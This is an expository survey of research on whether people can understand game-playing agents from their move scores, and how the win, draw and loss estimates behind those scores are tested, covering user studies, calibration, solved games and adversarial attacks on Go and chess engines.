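Researchers have tested whether people can use the Oregon State agent's move scores to rank agents, predict their moves and describe how they work. Participants ranked agents far better than chance, but they could also see who won each game. The scores did not reliably help participants predict the next move. When a design team added exact probabilities and other aids to the display, people described the agent somewhat better but predicted its moves no better, and perhaps worse.

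### Three charts of the same scores

Dodge and colleagues designed three interactive charts. Each plots the scores of all 36 squares, including occupied ones, at every decision the agent has made so far in the game.

| Chart | Layout | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores Through-Time | One column per decision, with a small rectangle for each square at the height of its score | Whether the agent's prospects are improving, and whether it played a high-scoring square | Individual squares, because rectangles with similar scores overlap |
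| Scores On-the-Board | A copy of the board, with a small chart in each square showing that square's score over time | Which part of the board the agent favours, and when a square's score changed | Which square has the highest score |
| Scores Best-to-Worst | All 36 scores from the latest decision in descending order, with earlier decisions in grey | How far the best move is ahead, and how many others are nearly as good | How the scores changed over the game |

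Hovering over a score highlights its square on the board, and hovering over a square highlights its scores. One participant found Scores Through-Time familiar because it resembles the win-probability charts that sports sites show for baseball games. Scores Through-Time shows an estimate for every move the agent could make, rather than the chances of two teams.

The charts plot only the score, so they don't show how likely a draw is. Small differences are also invisible. The lead of 0.0109 in the closer of the two decisions compared earlier is about half a percent of the chart's height.

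### Ranking six versions of one agent

Dodge and colleagues wanted to find out whether people could judge agents with these charts, so they needed agents whose relative strength they knew. They borrowed a method from software testing, in which engineers plant small errors in a program to see whether their tests catch them. They made each altered agent by copying the trained network and adding random noise to the weights of one layer. With six layers and four noise levels, they made 24 altered agents. They kept five that were spread fairly evenly in strength, added the original, and had every pair play 1,000 games.

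| Agent | Noise (standard deviation) | Wins in 5,000 games | Wins against random play | Record against the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4,470 | 98.2% | 726–274 |
| 2 | 0.1, layer 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 668–332 |
| 3 | 0.1, layer 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 526–474 |
| 4 | 1, layer 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 592–408 |
| 5 | 1, layer 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 909–79 |
| 6 | 1, layer 1 | 503 | 48.0% | – |

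The correct ranking of the agents depends partly on their opponents. Agent 5 beats a random player more often than agent 4 does, but it loses to agent 4. Agents 3 and 4 are almost evenly matched. Someone who watched them play five games would see agent 3 win the majority only about 55% of the time. A chart that shows how each agent evaluates its moves could therefore be more useful here than the results.

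Ten people each had up to two hours to rank the six agents from best to worst. They knew the agents only by colour. They chose which pairs to watch, stepped through the games with the charts while thinking aloud, and filled in a short form after each game.

Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly, which a random guess would do once in 720 attempts. Participants' rankings differed from the true ranks by an average total of about 4 places across the six agents, compared with 11.7 for random rankings. Of the 31 incorrect placements, 23 were off by one rank. Most participants identified the best and worst agents, but only three placed agent 3 or agent 4 correctly.

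Participants who watched more games ranked the agents much more accurately. Four participants watched many games for about three minutes each, and their total error averaged 2, compared with 5.6 for the five who watched fewer games more carefully. A small sample of games can easily mislead, because the weaker agent often wins. One of the careful viewers saw the best agent only once, in a game it lost to agent 3, and ranked it third. Another participant watched 34 games and got the whole order right, even though the weaker agent won about a quarter of those games.

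These results show that people can rank the agents when they have both the charts and the games, but not how much the charts helped. The study had no group without charts, and every participant could see who won. Both people with perfect rankings were among the four who watched many games. Asked what in the charts had helped them, these four often left the answer blank or wrote "Nothing", so they may have ranked the agents mainly by counting wins. One of the two with perfect rankings did credit the charts with the hardest comparison, putting agent 3 above agent 4 because its decisions "made a lot of sense" in the graphs, but one correct choice between two options could be chance.

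Dodge and colleagues define an explanation's resolution, by analogy with a microscope, as the smallest difference between agents that it lets people detect. To illustrate how to measure it, they grouped participants by the charts each had used most. The four who relied on Scores Through-Time had an average error of 3.5, and the one who combined the other two charts had an error of 6. Dodge and colleagues present this only as a demonstration because the groups were tiny and participants had chosen their own charts.

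Participants preferred different charts. Two used Scores Through-Time almost exclusively, and one spent 85% of the session on Scores Best-to-Worst. Another refused to use Scores On-the-Board because it looked too busy, although four people used it as their second choice. The participant who favoured Scores Best-to-Worst ran games for all six agents in parallel, advancing each by two moves before comparing their charts. This person at first thought a steep slope meant a good agent, but dropped the idea after seeing more moves. A steep slope means only that the agent rates some squares much higher than others, and those ratings may be wrong.

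The noise limits what the study can show about finding faults. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that it may imitate random errors better than the systematic ones that real training produces. For example, an agent that always overlooks diagonal threats might leave a clearer pattern in the charts than one with noise in a layer of its network.

### Predicting the next move

Koujalgi and colleagues recruited 86 people who were not studying computer science and randomly assigned them to eight conditions: no charts, one of the three charts, a pair, or all three. Everyone watched the same agent play three games. During a fourth game, they predicted its next move four times, starting after each side had placed one piece. They could look at the agent's scores for its earlier decisions but not for the one they had to predict, because they could have read the answer from the chart.

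Marking each answer right or wrong gave 10, 3, 3 and 80 correct answers out of 86 on the four predictions. Guessing at random among the empty squares would give two or three. The participants weren't guessing at random, though, since 53 of them chose the same square on the second prediction, and it was among the agent's four highest-scoring moves. The second and third positions offered a chance to make three in a row, and the fourth offered an immediate win. Groups are hard to compare on these scores when nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right.

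Koujalgi and colleagues therefore gave partial credit, using the agent's own evaluations. If the agent plays â and a person predicts a, then

Loss in value = V(â) − V(a)

Loss in rank = |R(â) − R(a)|

V is the agent's score for a move, and R is the move's rank in the agent's list, where the highest-scoring move has rank 1. Both losses are zero for a correct prediction. In the Four Towers decision described earlier, the attacks were worth 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. Predicting the second-best attack gives a loss in rank of 1 and a loss in value of 59, while predicting the third-best gives losses of 2 and 315. The second error is therefore twice as large as the first when measured by rank, but more than five times as large when measured by value.

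The table gives the average losses in the eight conditions:

| Charts available | Loss in rank, first prediction | Loss in rank, all four | Loss in value, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 4.4 | 0.056 |
| On-the-Board | 7.2 | 4.2 | 0.053 |
| Best-to-Worst | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.077 |
| Through-Time | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.071 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.065 |
| Through-Time and On-the-Board | 9.6 | 4.3 | 0.054 |
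| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | 15.4 | 5.9 | 0.067 |
| All three | 6.8 | 4.1 | 0.070 |

The only statistically significant result was a difference between the conditions in loss in rank on the first prediction (p = .0423). The difference came from the 13 people who had On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst. Their average loss was 15.4, close to the 16.5 that random guessing among the 34 empty squares would produce. Without that group, the differences were not significant (p = .681), although the other six chart groups all did better than the group without charts.

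The significant result is weak evidence that this pair of charts does harm. Testing four predictions gives four chances for a difference to appear by luck, and the usual correction for four tests would require a p-value below .0125. It is also unclear why two charts would do harm when each chart alone did not and all three together did not.

Which group did best can depend on the measure. People with only Best-to-Worst had the lowest loss in rank and the highest loss in value. Most of the loss in value came from the last prediction, where the agent had a winning move. The groups averaged about 11 people, so a few who missed that move could greatly increase the average loss in value while adding only a few places to the loss in rank.

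Koujalgi and colleagues also pooled each group's predictions as votes and compared them with the agent's full list of moves. They started from rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two ranked lists are and gives more weight to the top places. A group in which everyone had predicted the winning move scored only 0.57, because its list contained a single square and the measure penalised every empty place below it. The researchers' corrected version stops the penalty where the shorter list ends, which raises the score to 1. No chart was consistently best by this measure either.

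Several features of the experiment made it hard for any chart to help. The agent's scores change after every move, so a person must work out how it would score a position it has not yet evaluated. Agents of this kind also choose partly at random, and on the first prediction the two best squares were almost tied. One participant without charts wrote that it was "difficult to predict Sky sometimes", referring to the agent by its colour. Koujalgi and colleagues could not tell whether people with several charts had looked at all of them, and participants received $20 regardless of accuracy. Their paper mistakenly describes the task on the 36-square board as a choice among 144 actions, a figure that comes from multiplying 9 by 4 by 4.

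The result was the same when participants had far fewer choices. Koujalgi and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which 124 people watched the Four Towers agent make 14 decisions and predicted which of four areas it would attack. One group saw bar charts that split each attack's expected points by type of reward, another saw maps of the objects that most affected the agent's estimates, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The groups did not differ reliably in loss of rank (p = .59) or loss of value (p = .87). Koujalgi and colleagues also built a statistical model that accounted for the objects on the map, and their procedure for removing unhelpful variables dropped the type of explanation first.

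### Redesigning the charts for different users

A chart can contain the right information and still not help the person using it. Anderson and colleagues followed a team of five computer scientists who were improving a web version of the three charts. The team used GenderMag, a method in which designers step through their software from a fictional user's viewpoint. Their user, Abi, avoids risk, has little confidence with computers and likes to gather a lot of information before acting. These traits are more common among women, but the method is based on how people solve problems rather than on their gender.

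The team found 38 problems and fixed 20. One concerned Scores Best-to-Worst, where blue rectangles show the latest scores and grey ones show earlier scores. The team thought Abi might decide that working out the difference was not worth the time, so they added a legend. They also added labels that link each score to a square and arrows that mark the latest move.

In the early sessions, the game team and two teams building farming tools never considered a user who thought the AI was wrong. This was a serious omission for the game team, whose charts are meant to help people find an agent's mistakes. The game team noticed it and suggested a separate path through the exercise for a user who doubts the output. With that path, the teams found problems they had missed, and one farming team realised that its interface gave a doubtful user nothing to do.

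Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, tested the redesigned charts with 69 people who had no background in AI. Of these, 34 got the original version and 35 got the new one. The new version showed the exact win, loss and draw probabilities when a user hovered over a score. It also had a table of the agent's top five moves at its previous decision, with the score and all three probabilities for each. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the experiment tested the whole redesign and not the probabilities alone.

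Participants watched three games, made 17 predictions and answered written questions about the agent's behaviour and mistakes. Hamid and colleagues awarded points for correct remarks and deducted points for incorrect ones. Users of the new version averaged 129 points, compared with 109 for users of the original (p = .0489). Users of the new version also had about four times the odds of noting that the agent picks high-scoring squares, while users of the original had 3.7 times the odds of calling the agent random or illogical. Visible numbers plausibly made the rule for choosing moves easier to recognise.

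The evidence for better understanding is weaker than it appears from the p-value. Hamid and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement, because earlier research on GenderMag had found benefits. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .098. Their scoring also counts every mention of an idea, so people who write more can earn more points. Users of the new version did mention the charts more often, an average of 18.8 times versus 15.3.

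Some of the scoring rules are debatable too. The most points, 15, go to the remark that the agent doesn't consider its opponent's moves, but the network does receive the opponent's pieces as input, although it underestimates their threats. The rules also give 2 points for saying that the agent picks high-scoring squares and 10 for saying that it doesn't. Each remark might fit different moves, but the total score doesn't show whether a person has a consistent understanding of the agent.

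Predictions did not improve with the redesigned version. The average loss in value was 0.113 with the original and 0.126 with the redesign (p = .0889). Hamid and colleagues think the redesign may have done harm, while Anderson and colleagues report the same result as no significant difference. The two groups did almost equally well on 11 of the 17 predictions and differed visibly on the other six.

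The table of top moves explains part of the difference. It lists the moves the agent rated highest at its previous decision, before the opponent replied, and its numbers were accurate for that earlier position. Users of the new version chose a move from the list slightly more often, in 3.9 of 14 predictions compared with 3.5 for the other group (p = .0134). This helped when the position had changed little. Before one move in the first game, however, the position had changed so much that the agent's next move was not on the list. Only 8 of the 35 people with the new version predicted that move, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original.

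Hamid and colleagues suggest that describing an agent and predicting it require different kinds of knowledge. A person can know that the agent picks the highest score without being able to work out the scores for a new position, which takes practice. They report that, in the original analysis of the Four Towers data, people who saw both types of explanation understood the agent better than those who saw one or none, but no group predicted its attacks reliably better. They argue that researchers should test prediction only when users need to predict the agent. A person buying a self-driving car may need to know when it will brake for a pedestrian, but not which route it will choose.

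The redesign was meant to help people like Abi, and those who shared most of Abi's traits scored higher on understanding with the new version, averaging 141 points compared with 113. Women's average score rose significantly, from 99 points to 128. Men's scores also rose, but not significantly. The gap between men's and women's median scores shrank from 44 points to 24. These comparisons also used one-tailed tests, and finding a significant gain only among women doesn't establish that they gained more than men. None of these groups became better at predicting the agent.

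### Win percentages and human play

Many Go and chess players look at move evaluations to improve their own play. A controlled test of whether this works would measure how well people play, show evaluations to a randomly chosen half, and then measure everyone's play again. *State2Explanation* (2023) uses nearly this design for Connect 4. Participants play three scored games, watch an expert program play three, and then play three more scored games. Only some participants see explanations while they watch. The explanations name concepts rather than give move values, so the experiment doesn't test outcome displays, but the same procedure could.

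The evidence from Go is observational and covers far more games. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined about 1.36 million moves that 357 Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they calculated

Gap = V(position after the AI's move) − V(position after the player's move)

where V is a strong Go program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. This is the loss in value with the roles reversed, because here the program grades a person's move instead of a person's guess about the program. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points and the median 1.7, so a minority of large mistakes accounted for much of the total.

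Shin and colleagues compared how two kinds of information affected professional Go players. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study its moves but not its evaluations. From October 2017, they could use open-source programs such as Leela Zero to see the estimated chance of winning in any position, how much each alternative would lower that chance, and the predicted continuation. Their moves improved after these programs became available, but not meaningfully after AlphaGo's win. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing the program's reasoning rather than from its moves alone.

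The timing supports that conclusion but does not isolate the effect of the percentages. The open-source programs also showed continuations and could analyze any position a player entered, so players had much more to study than AlphaGo's published games. Players may also have needed more than the 19 months between the two events to learn from AlphaGo's play. All professionals gained access to the new programs at about the same time, so there is no comparable group without access.

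*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also found that professionals played better after a Go program became publicly available. Across 749,190 moves, the gains were largest early in the game, and players' moves matched the program's suggestions more closely. Opening positions recur often enough for players to memorise good replies, so some of the improvement may come from copying moves rather than from judging positions better. If a program similar to the one players studied also grades their moves, copying narrows the measured gap between their moves and the grading program's, whether or not their judgement has improved.

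Players may also learn from an AI's moves without seeing any evaluations, for example by watching a new opening move succeed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) finds that professionals' decisions improved after AlphaGo's victory. It describes people picking up new ideas from machines and then developing further ideas of their own.

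## Testing whether the probabilities are correct

The Go studies graded professionals by a program's estimates of their chance of winning, which works only if those estimates are correct. Finding an agent's mistakes from win, loss and draw probabilities also depends on those probabilities being correct. A tester can compare the estimates with the results of many games, but only for moves that someone played.

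### Calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities are calibrated if events with a stated probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. To check an agent, a tester collects many moves, groups them by their estimated chance of winning, and compares each group's average estimate with the share of its moves that led to wins. Draws and losses need the same check, because an expected score can be accurate even when the win, draw and loss probabilities behind it are wrong. For example, in the human games that Park analysed, Stockfish's self-play curves get the expected score almost right but predict far too many draws.

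Calibrated estimates can still be useless. Suppose an agent wins 50% of its games, loses 40% and draws 10%. If it showed those three numbers for every move in every position, it would be calibrated, but the numbers would not help anyone tell a winning move from a blunder.

A common measure that penalises both faults comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed the question of how to grade forecasts that give probabilities. For a game with three possible results, the Brier score of one forecast is

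B = (W − w)² + (D − d)² + (L − l)²

The Brier score compares a forecast with the actual result by giving the outcome that happened a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0. It is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities, and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong result. A forecast of 0.7 win, 0.2 draw and 0.1 loss scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 after a win, 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14 after a draw and 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34 after a loss. A tester averages the score over many forecasts.

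If those three probabilities are correct, the forecast's Brier score averages 0.46, where lower is better. Forecasting a certain win would average 0.60, and giving each result one third would always score 0.67. No forecast beats the true probabilities on average, so an agent can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. The 0.46 comes entirely from the uncertainty of the game, so Brier scores are comparable only between agents tested on the same positions.

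Probabilities that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong in a rare type of position. Suppose an agent gives 10,000 moves an 80% chance of winning, with no draws possible. For 100 of them, the network misjudges a pattern in the position, and the true chance is 10%. If the other 9,900 moves win 80.7% of the time, the total is 8,000 wins and the calibration looks perfect. The average Brier score is 0.32, and an agent that recognised the pattern would score about 0.31. Few testers would notice that difference, but an opponent who could steer every game into the pattern would win 90% of the time.

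### Moves that nobody played

In a position with 30 legal moves, a game tests only the estimate for the move played. The played moves are also a biased sample, because the agent chose them for their high estimates. An agent's game records could therefore show good calibration even if its estimates for rejected moves were useless. A person who asks why the agent avoided a move depends on those estimates.

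The direct test is to force the agent to play a move it rejected, then finish the game with the players that the estimate assumes. For the Oregon State agent, that means random play. Measuring a chance of about 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 games per move, or 11,000 for a position with 30 legal moves. A faster method is to take thousands of positions, force one randomly chosen legal move in each, finish each game once and group the results by estimate. This checks the calibration of the estimates as a whole, but not whether any one estimate is right.

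Some researchers check the probabilities against deeper analysis instead of finished games. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which builds test positions for Go agents based on language models, uses the Go program KataGo to evaluate each candidate move separately. It forces the move, then runs a search limited to 1,000 visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the analysis. It compares moves first by the predicted margin in points, because winning chances bunch together near 0% or 100% in one-sided positions. The reference values are still estimates, and if a tester used them to check KataGo itself, the same errors in judgment could affect both the reference values and the probabilities being tested.

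Longer analysis changes some estimates considerably. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares a large book of analysed openings for 9x9 Go with its 2024 version. Most lines rated as drawn in the old book stayed that way, and the estimates for clearly inferior moves moved closer to 0% or 100%. Many of the large changes affected moves that had been rated close to a draw but a few points below the preferred move. Some positions deep in the book flipped from winning to losing, though the post's author knew of no major opening line that did. In a table of moves, the estimates just below the top one may therefore be less reliable than the top one.

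Illegal moves have no results, and their values are meaningless unless training gave them a target. A tester should exclude them even for the Oregon State agent, which had such a target, because otherwise the test will partly measure how well the network learned the target chosen for illegal moves.

Testers can also find errors without knowing any results, by comparing estimates that should agree. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) does this with Lc0. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the position's value should be the same before and after it, once the sign is reversed for the other player. The tests use 400,000 positions from a game database and 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board should not change the value. A large gap between two such estimates proves that at least one is wrong, but agreement is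 much weaker evidence that they are right, because the network may make the same mistake in both.

### Positions with known results

Solved games remove most of these difficulties. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, and a solver by Pascal Pons can compute the result of every legal move in any of them under perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses this solver's scores, which are positive for a forced win, zero for a forced draw and negative for a forced loss, with faster wins scoring higher. A move that wins immediately scores (43 − m)/2 when m discs are already on the board, which is 16 after 11 discs and 6 after 31. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses the same solver and contrasts it with a Hex solver that gives only the result, not how many moves away it is.

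To check a move's win, loss and draw probabilities, a tester only needs the sign of the move's value under perfect play, which shows whether it wins, loses or draws. The probability of that result should be 1 and the other two 0, so the tester can calculate a Brier score for every legal move, including moves that no sensible player would make. This comparison is fair only if the agent is supposed to predict perfect play.

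Checking the probabilities for moves that end the game requires no solver and no such assumption. The Oregon State agent's forecast for its winning square has a Brier score of 0.29, while a correct forecast would score zero.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on it until it played perfectly, then compared its value for every legal position with the true one. Many values were badly wrong, mostly in positions that were rare or absent in training. In some of them, the policy chose the winning move while the value output predicted a loss. Values run from −1 to 1, so the squared error can be as high as 4, though a program that always output zero would never have one above 1. Judging by the improvement they report for their own method, about 4% of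 positions had a squared error above 3. Their measure of how poorly the values carried over to unfamiliar positions averaged 1.44.

Grupen and colleagues then looked for such positions in larger games by making AlphaZero play the move it considered least likely at every turn. In 100,000 games of each, they found 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions in tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-4 board, with an average squared error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 2.36. They selected these positions for their errors, so the averages don't describe the typical position. But a display of every legal move also has to evaluate positions that follow bad moves, to fill its lower rows, and a program that learns from its own good games gets little training on them.

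Grupen and colleagues reduced the errors with two changes to training. The program sometimes chose its moves by value instead of policy, and it trained on the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped boards whose values differed most from the original board's. The average errors on the selected positions fell to 1.20 and 1.29. These positions were selected because the old network failed on them, which favours any new network, so part of the gain may not carry over to other positions. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, starting the training games from random positions removed nearly all the large errors, but the researchers say this isn't practical in complex games.

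*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used tablebases to check whether the chess engine Lc0 preserved wins and draws in endings with three or four pieces. When each side had a king and one pawn, Lc0's policy alone made 20,884 mistakes in 4.7 million positions, and a search with 400 simulations cut that to 423. With queen against rook, the policy went wrong in 0.15% of won positions but in 2% of drawn ones. Draws make up only 3.4% of the positions in that ending, so an overall error rate would largely hide the higher error rate in drawn positions.

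These figures count wrong moves, and Haque and colleagues leave a systematic test of the values to future work. Such a test might find errors like the one in their example where two king moves win and a third only draws. Lc0's network gave the drawing move a value of 0.91 and the winning moves 0.85 and 0.39, so a user who ranked the moves by value would put the only mistake first. The search also favored the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

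### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one on the list tends to be too high. Suppose that the action-value agent of Ruoss and colleagues compares 30 moves that are all worth exactly 0.50, and that its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of 30 such errors averages 2.04 standard deviations, so the highest displayed value averages

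0.50 + 2.04 × 0.03 ≈ 0.56

The agent plays the move with the highest estimated value and scores 0.50. The estimate tends to exceed the score because of selection bias, since a move is more likely to rank first if its value is overestimated. With ten equal moves, the highest estimate would average 0.55, and with two it would average 0.52.

A tester who looked only at the played moves would find the agent overconfident by six percentage points. Subtracting 0.06 from every estimate would correct the average for those moves, but the average over all the moves would then be 0.44, which is too low. It is better to estimate the chosen move again with independent errors, because the new estimate averages 0.50. A second network's errors may not be independent enough, because networks trained on the same data can share mistakes.

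The bias depends on how close the moves are in value. If one move is worth 0.70 and the rest 0.50, the best move ranks first almost every time and its estimate is right on average. Errors that affect all the moves in a position equally don't create selection bias, because they don't change the order. If three quarters of the error variance were shared by all the moves, the bias in the example would halve to 0.03, but the shared error would still make all the estimates too high or too low.

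### How KataGo lost games it seemed certain to win

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker leads KataGo into building a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. The attacker loses to human amateurs.

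In a typical game that KataGo lost to the attacker, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. A 99% forecast of a win has a Brier score of 1.96 if the game is lost, which is almost the worst possible. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

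KataGo's predictions were much more accurate in games against itself, so a calibration test on those games would not have revealed the fault. People can also reach these positions without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning against the newer networks, except when they searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network that used 4,096 visits.

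*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by a new attacker |
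|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, a different attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences usually stopped the attacks that the program had trained against, and they often made new ones harder to find. The attacker that won 81% of games in the table won only 4% when the defended program used 4,096 visits. But none of the defences held against every new attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Another attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

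Because the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that practises only against a copy of itself may never meet an opponent who exploits its mistake. These tests measure games lost, not the accuracy of the displayed percentages. The newest network tested is from May 2024.

Unusual patterns can mislead a Go network even without an attacker. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a problem in which Black can save a group by first letting White capture several stones. An AlphaZero-style network wrongly favoured White in two consecutive positions from this problem, rating the first 0.99 for White and the second −0.61 for Black on a scale from −1 to 1. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

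### Fortresses and hidden checkmates in chess

A fortress is a chess position in which the weaker side has blocked every way in, so the stronger side can't win despite its extra material. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), an earlier paper on Chessformer, describes a fortress that Lc0 built against Stockfish in a computer tournament. Stockfish evaluated the position at +7 in its own favour after searching 11 billion positions. Monroe and Chalmers equate an evaluation above +3 with a chance of winning above 99%. Stockfish's evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw.

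For a fortress position, Monroe and Chalmers' largest network gave Lc0's side a 2.2% chance of winning, 76.3% of drawing and 21.5% of losing. If the result is a draw, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.10, while a forecast of 99% loss and 1% draw would score 1.96. But they chose the position to illustrate their network's strengths, so it doesn't show how often the network evaluates fortresses correctly.

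A similar game took place in April 2025, in a match that Stockfish won against Lc0. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that Stockfish's evaluation showed a practically certain win when Lc0 gave up its queen to set up a fortress, but the fortress held and the game was drawn after 132 moves.

More search doesn't easily fix the error, because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for a long time without losing its material advantage. According to *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, Stockfish doesn't detect the draw until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The post adds that fortresses are fairly rare and that every change to Stockfish has to pass tests in self-play games, where recognising fortresses historically didn't add enough strength to justify more complicated code. Testing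 changes by their average results can therefore leave a known error in place.

The Stockfish 18 announcement says that this version evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier ones, but gives no measurements. The Stockfish 19 announcement doesn't mention fortresses, but says that a strong Leela network rescored the training positions, which might help if that network evaluates fortresses well.

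Solved chess variants provide firmer evidence of the same kind of error. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a version of chess on a 5-by-5 board is a draw. An adapted Stockfish gave evaluations of up to +6 in positions that were completely equal. But Stockfish's developers had designed its evaluation function for the full board, so errors on a smaller one are less surprising.

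Lc0 has made the opposite mistake, missing a win. *Chess AI* (2021) discusses a puzzle with a forced checkmate in which Lc0 searched 60 million positions and gave its five highest-rated moves chances of winning between 4.2% and 5.9%. The knight check that starts the winning line ranked fourth, with 4.9%, and received only 7.4% of the search effort. The line includes a sacrifice when the attacker is already behind in material, so it looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

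### Language models' estimates

Recent tests of how well language models judge games often ask about a whole game instead of single moves. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to predict the outcomes of 121 board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, from the rules alone. The researchers converted the answers into an expected result between −1 and 1. For 78 of the games, they could compare this with an estimate of the result of perfect play.

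| Forecaster | Within 0.5 of the perfect-play result | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 60% | 0.42 |
| o3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 0.15 |
| Simulated games with random moves | 57% | 0.43 |
| Simulated games with Monte Carlo tree search | 91% | 0.06 |

Of the language models, GPT-5 came closest to the perfect result, and models that reason before answering generally did better than those that don't. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Random play was about as far from the perfect result as GPT-4's direct answers, which suggests how much an agent trained on random games can misjudge competent play.

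GPT-5's estimates were closer to perfect play than o3's but further from people's predictions. Neither comparison shows which model would better forecast games between beginners, since the study didn't use results from such games. The figures also can't show whether a model's draw probabilities are right, because an expected result doesn't determine the chance of a draw.

Other tests use single positions. *ChessQA* (2025) gives a language model a chess position and asks which of five values, from −400 to 400 centipawns, is closest to Stockfish's evaluation. The positions are split evenly among five categories, from losing to winning, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asks the model to give its own number and also checks consistency, for example by swapping the colours or mirroring the board. It counts two answers as disagreeing about the state of the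 game if they differ by more than 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a bishop or knight.

Both tests compare the model with an engine's evaluation, which can be wrong, and neither requires the model to give win, draw and loss probabilities for each legal move. In Connect Four, a language model could give these three probabilities for each open column, of which there are at most seven, and researchers could use the solver's results to calculate a Brier score for every move.

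## What the numbers do not explain

If an agent's well-calibrated display gives one move a 70% chance of winning and another 40%, the reader knows which move is better and by how much, but not which threat, plan or feature of the position makes the difference. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this complaint about any single value, which it says provides the "what" but not the "why".

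Separate probabilities for a win, a loss and a draw also do not show what a move threatens or blocks. In the earlier tic-tac-toe position, X holds squares 1 and 9, O holds 2 and 5, and it is X's turn. Under random play, moves to squares 3 and 4 have the same three probabilities. But a move to square 3 threatens the right-hand column and blocks a diagonal, while a move to square 4 threatens the left-hand column and blocks the middle row.

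The numbers also don't show whether the agent's reason for choosing a move would still hold in a similar position. A user can move one piece and run the agent again, but the new estimates show only that the probabilities changed, not why.

### Likely continuations and winning lines

A program that searches can use the positions it examined to help explain its moves. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, built tools that explain Monte Carlo tree search in Connect Four and in Breakthrough, a game in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board. The user can ask why the program chose its move or why it didn't choose a particular alternative, or can explore the tree position by position. The answers include the most likely next moves and the main alternatives. In Connect Four, the answers also compare two moves by how often each leads to a particular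 winning line of four.

The same comparison is possible by hand in the tic-tac-toe position. The table sorts the 24 random continuations after squares 8 and 7 by the line that ends the game:

| How the game ends | X plays 8 | X plays 7 |
|---|---|---|
| X completes the bottom row | 10 | 8 |
| X completes the right-hand column | 4 | 0 |
| X completes the left-hand column | 0 | 4 |
| O completes the middle column | 0 | 10 |
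| O completes a diagonal | 4 | 0 |
| O completes the middle row | 2 | 2 |
| Draw | 4 | 0 |

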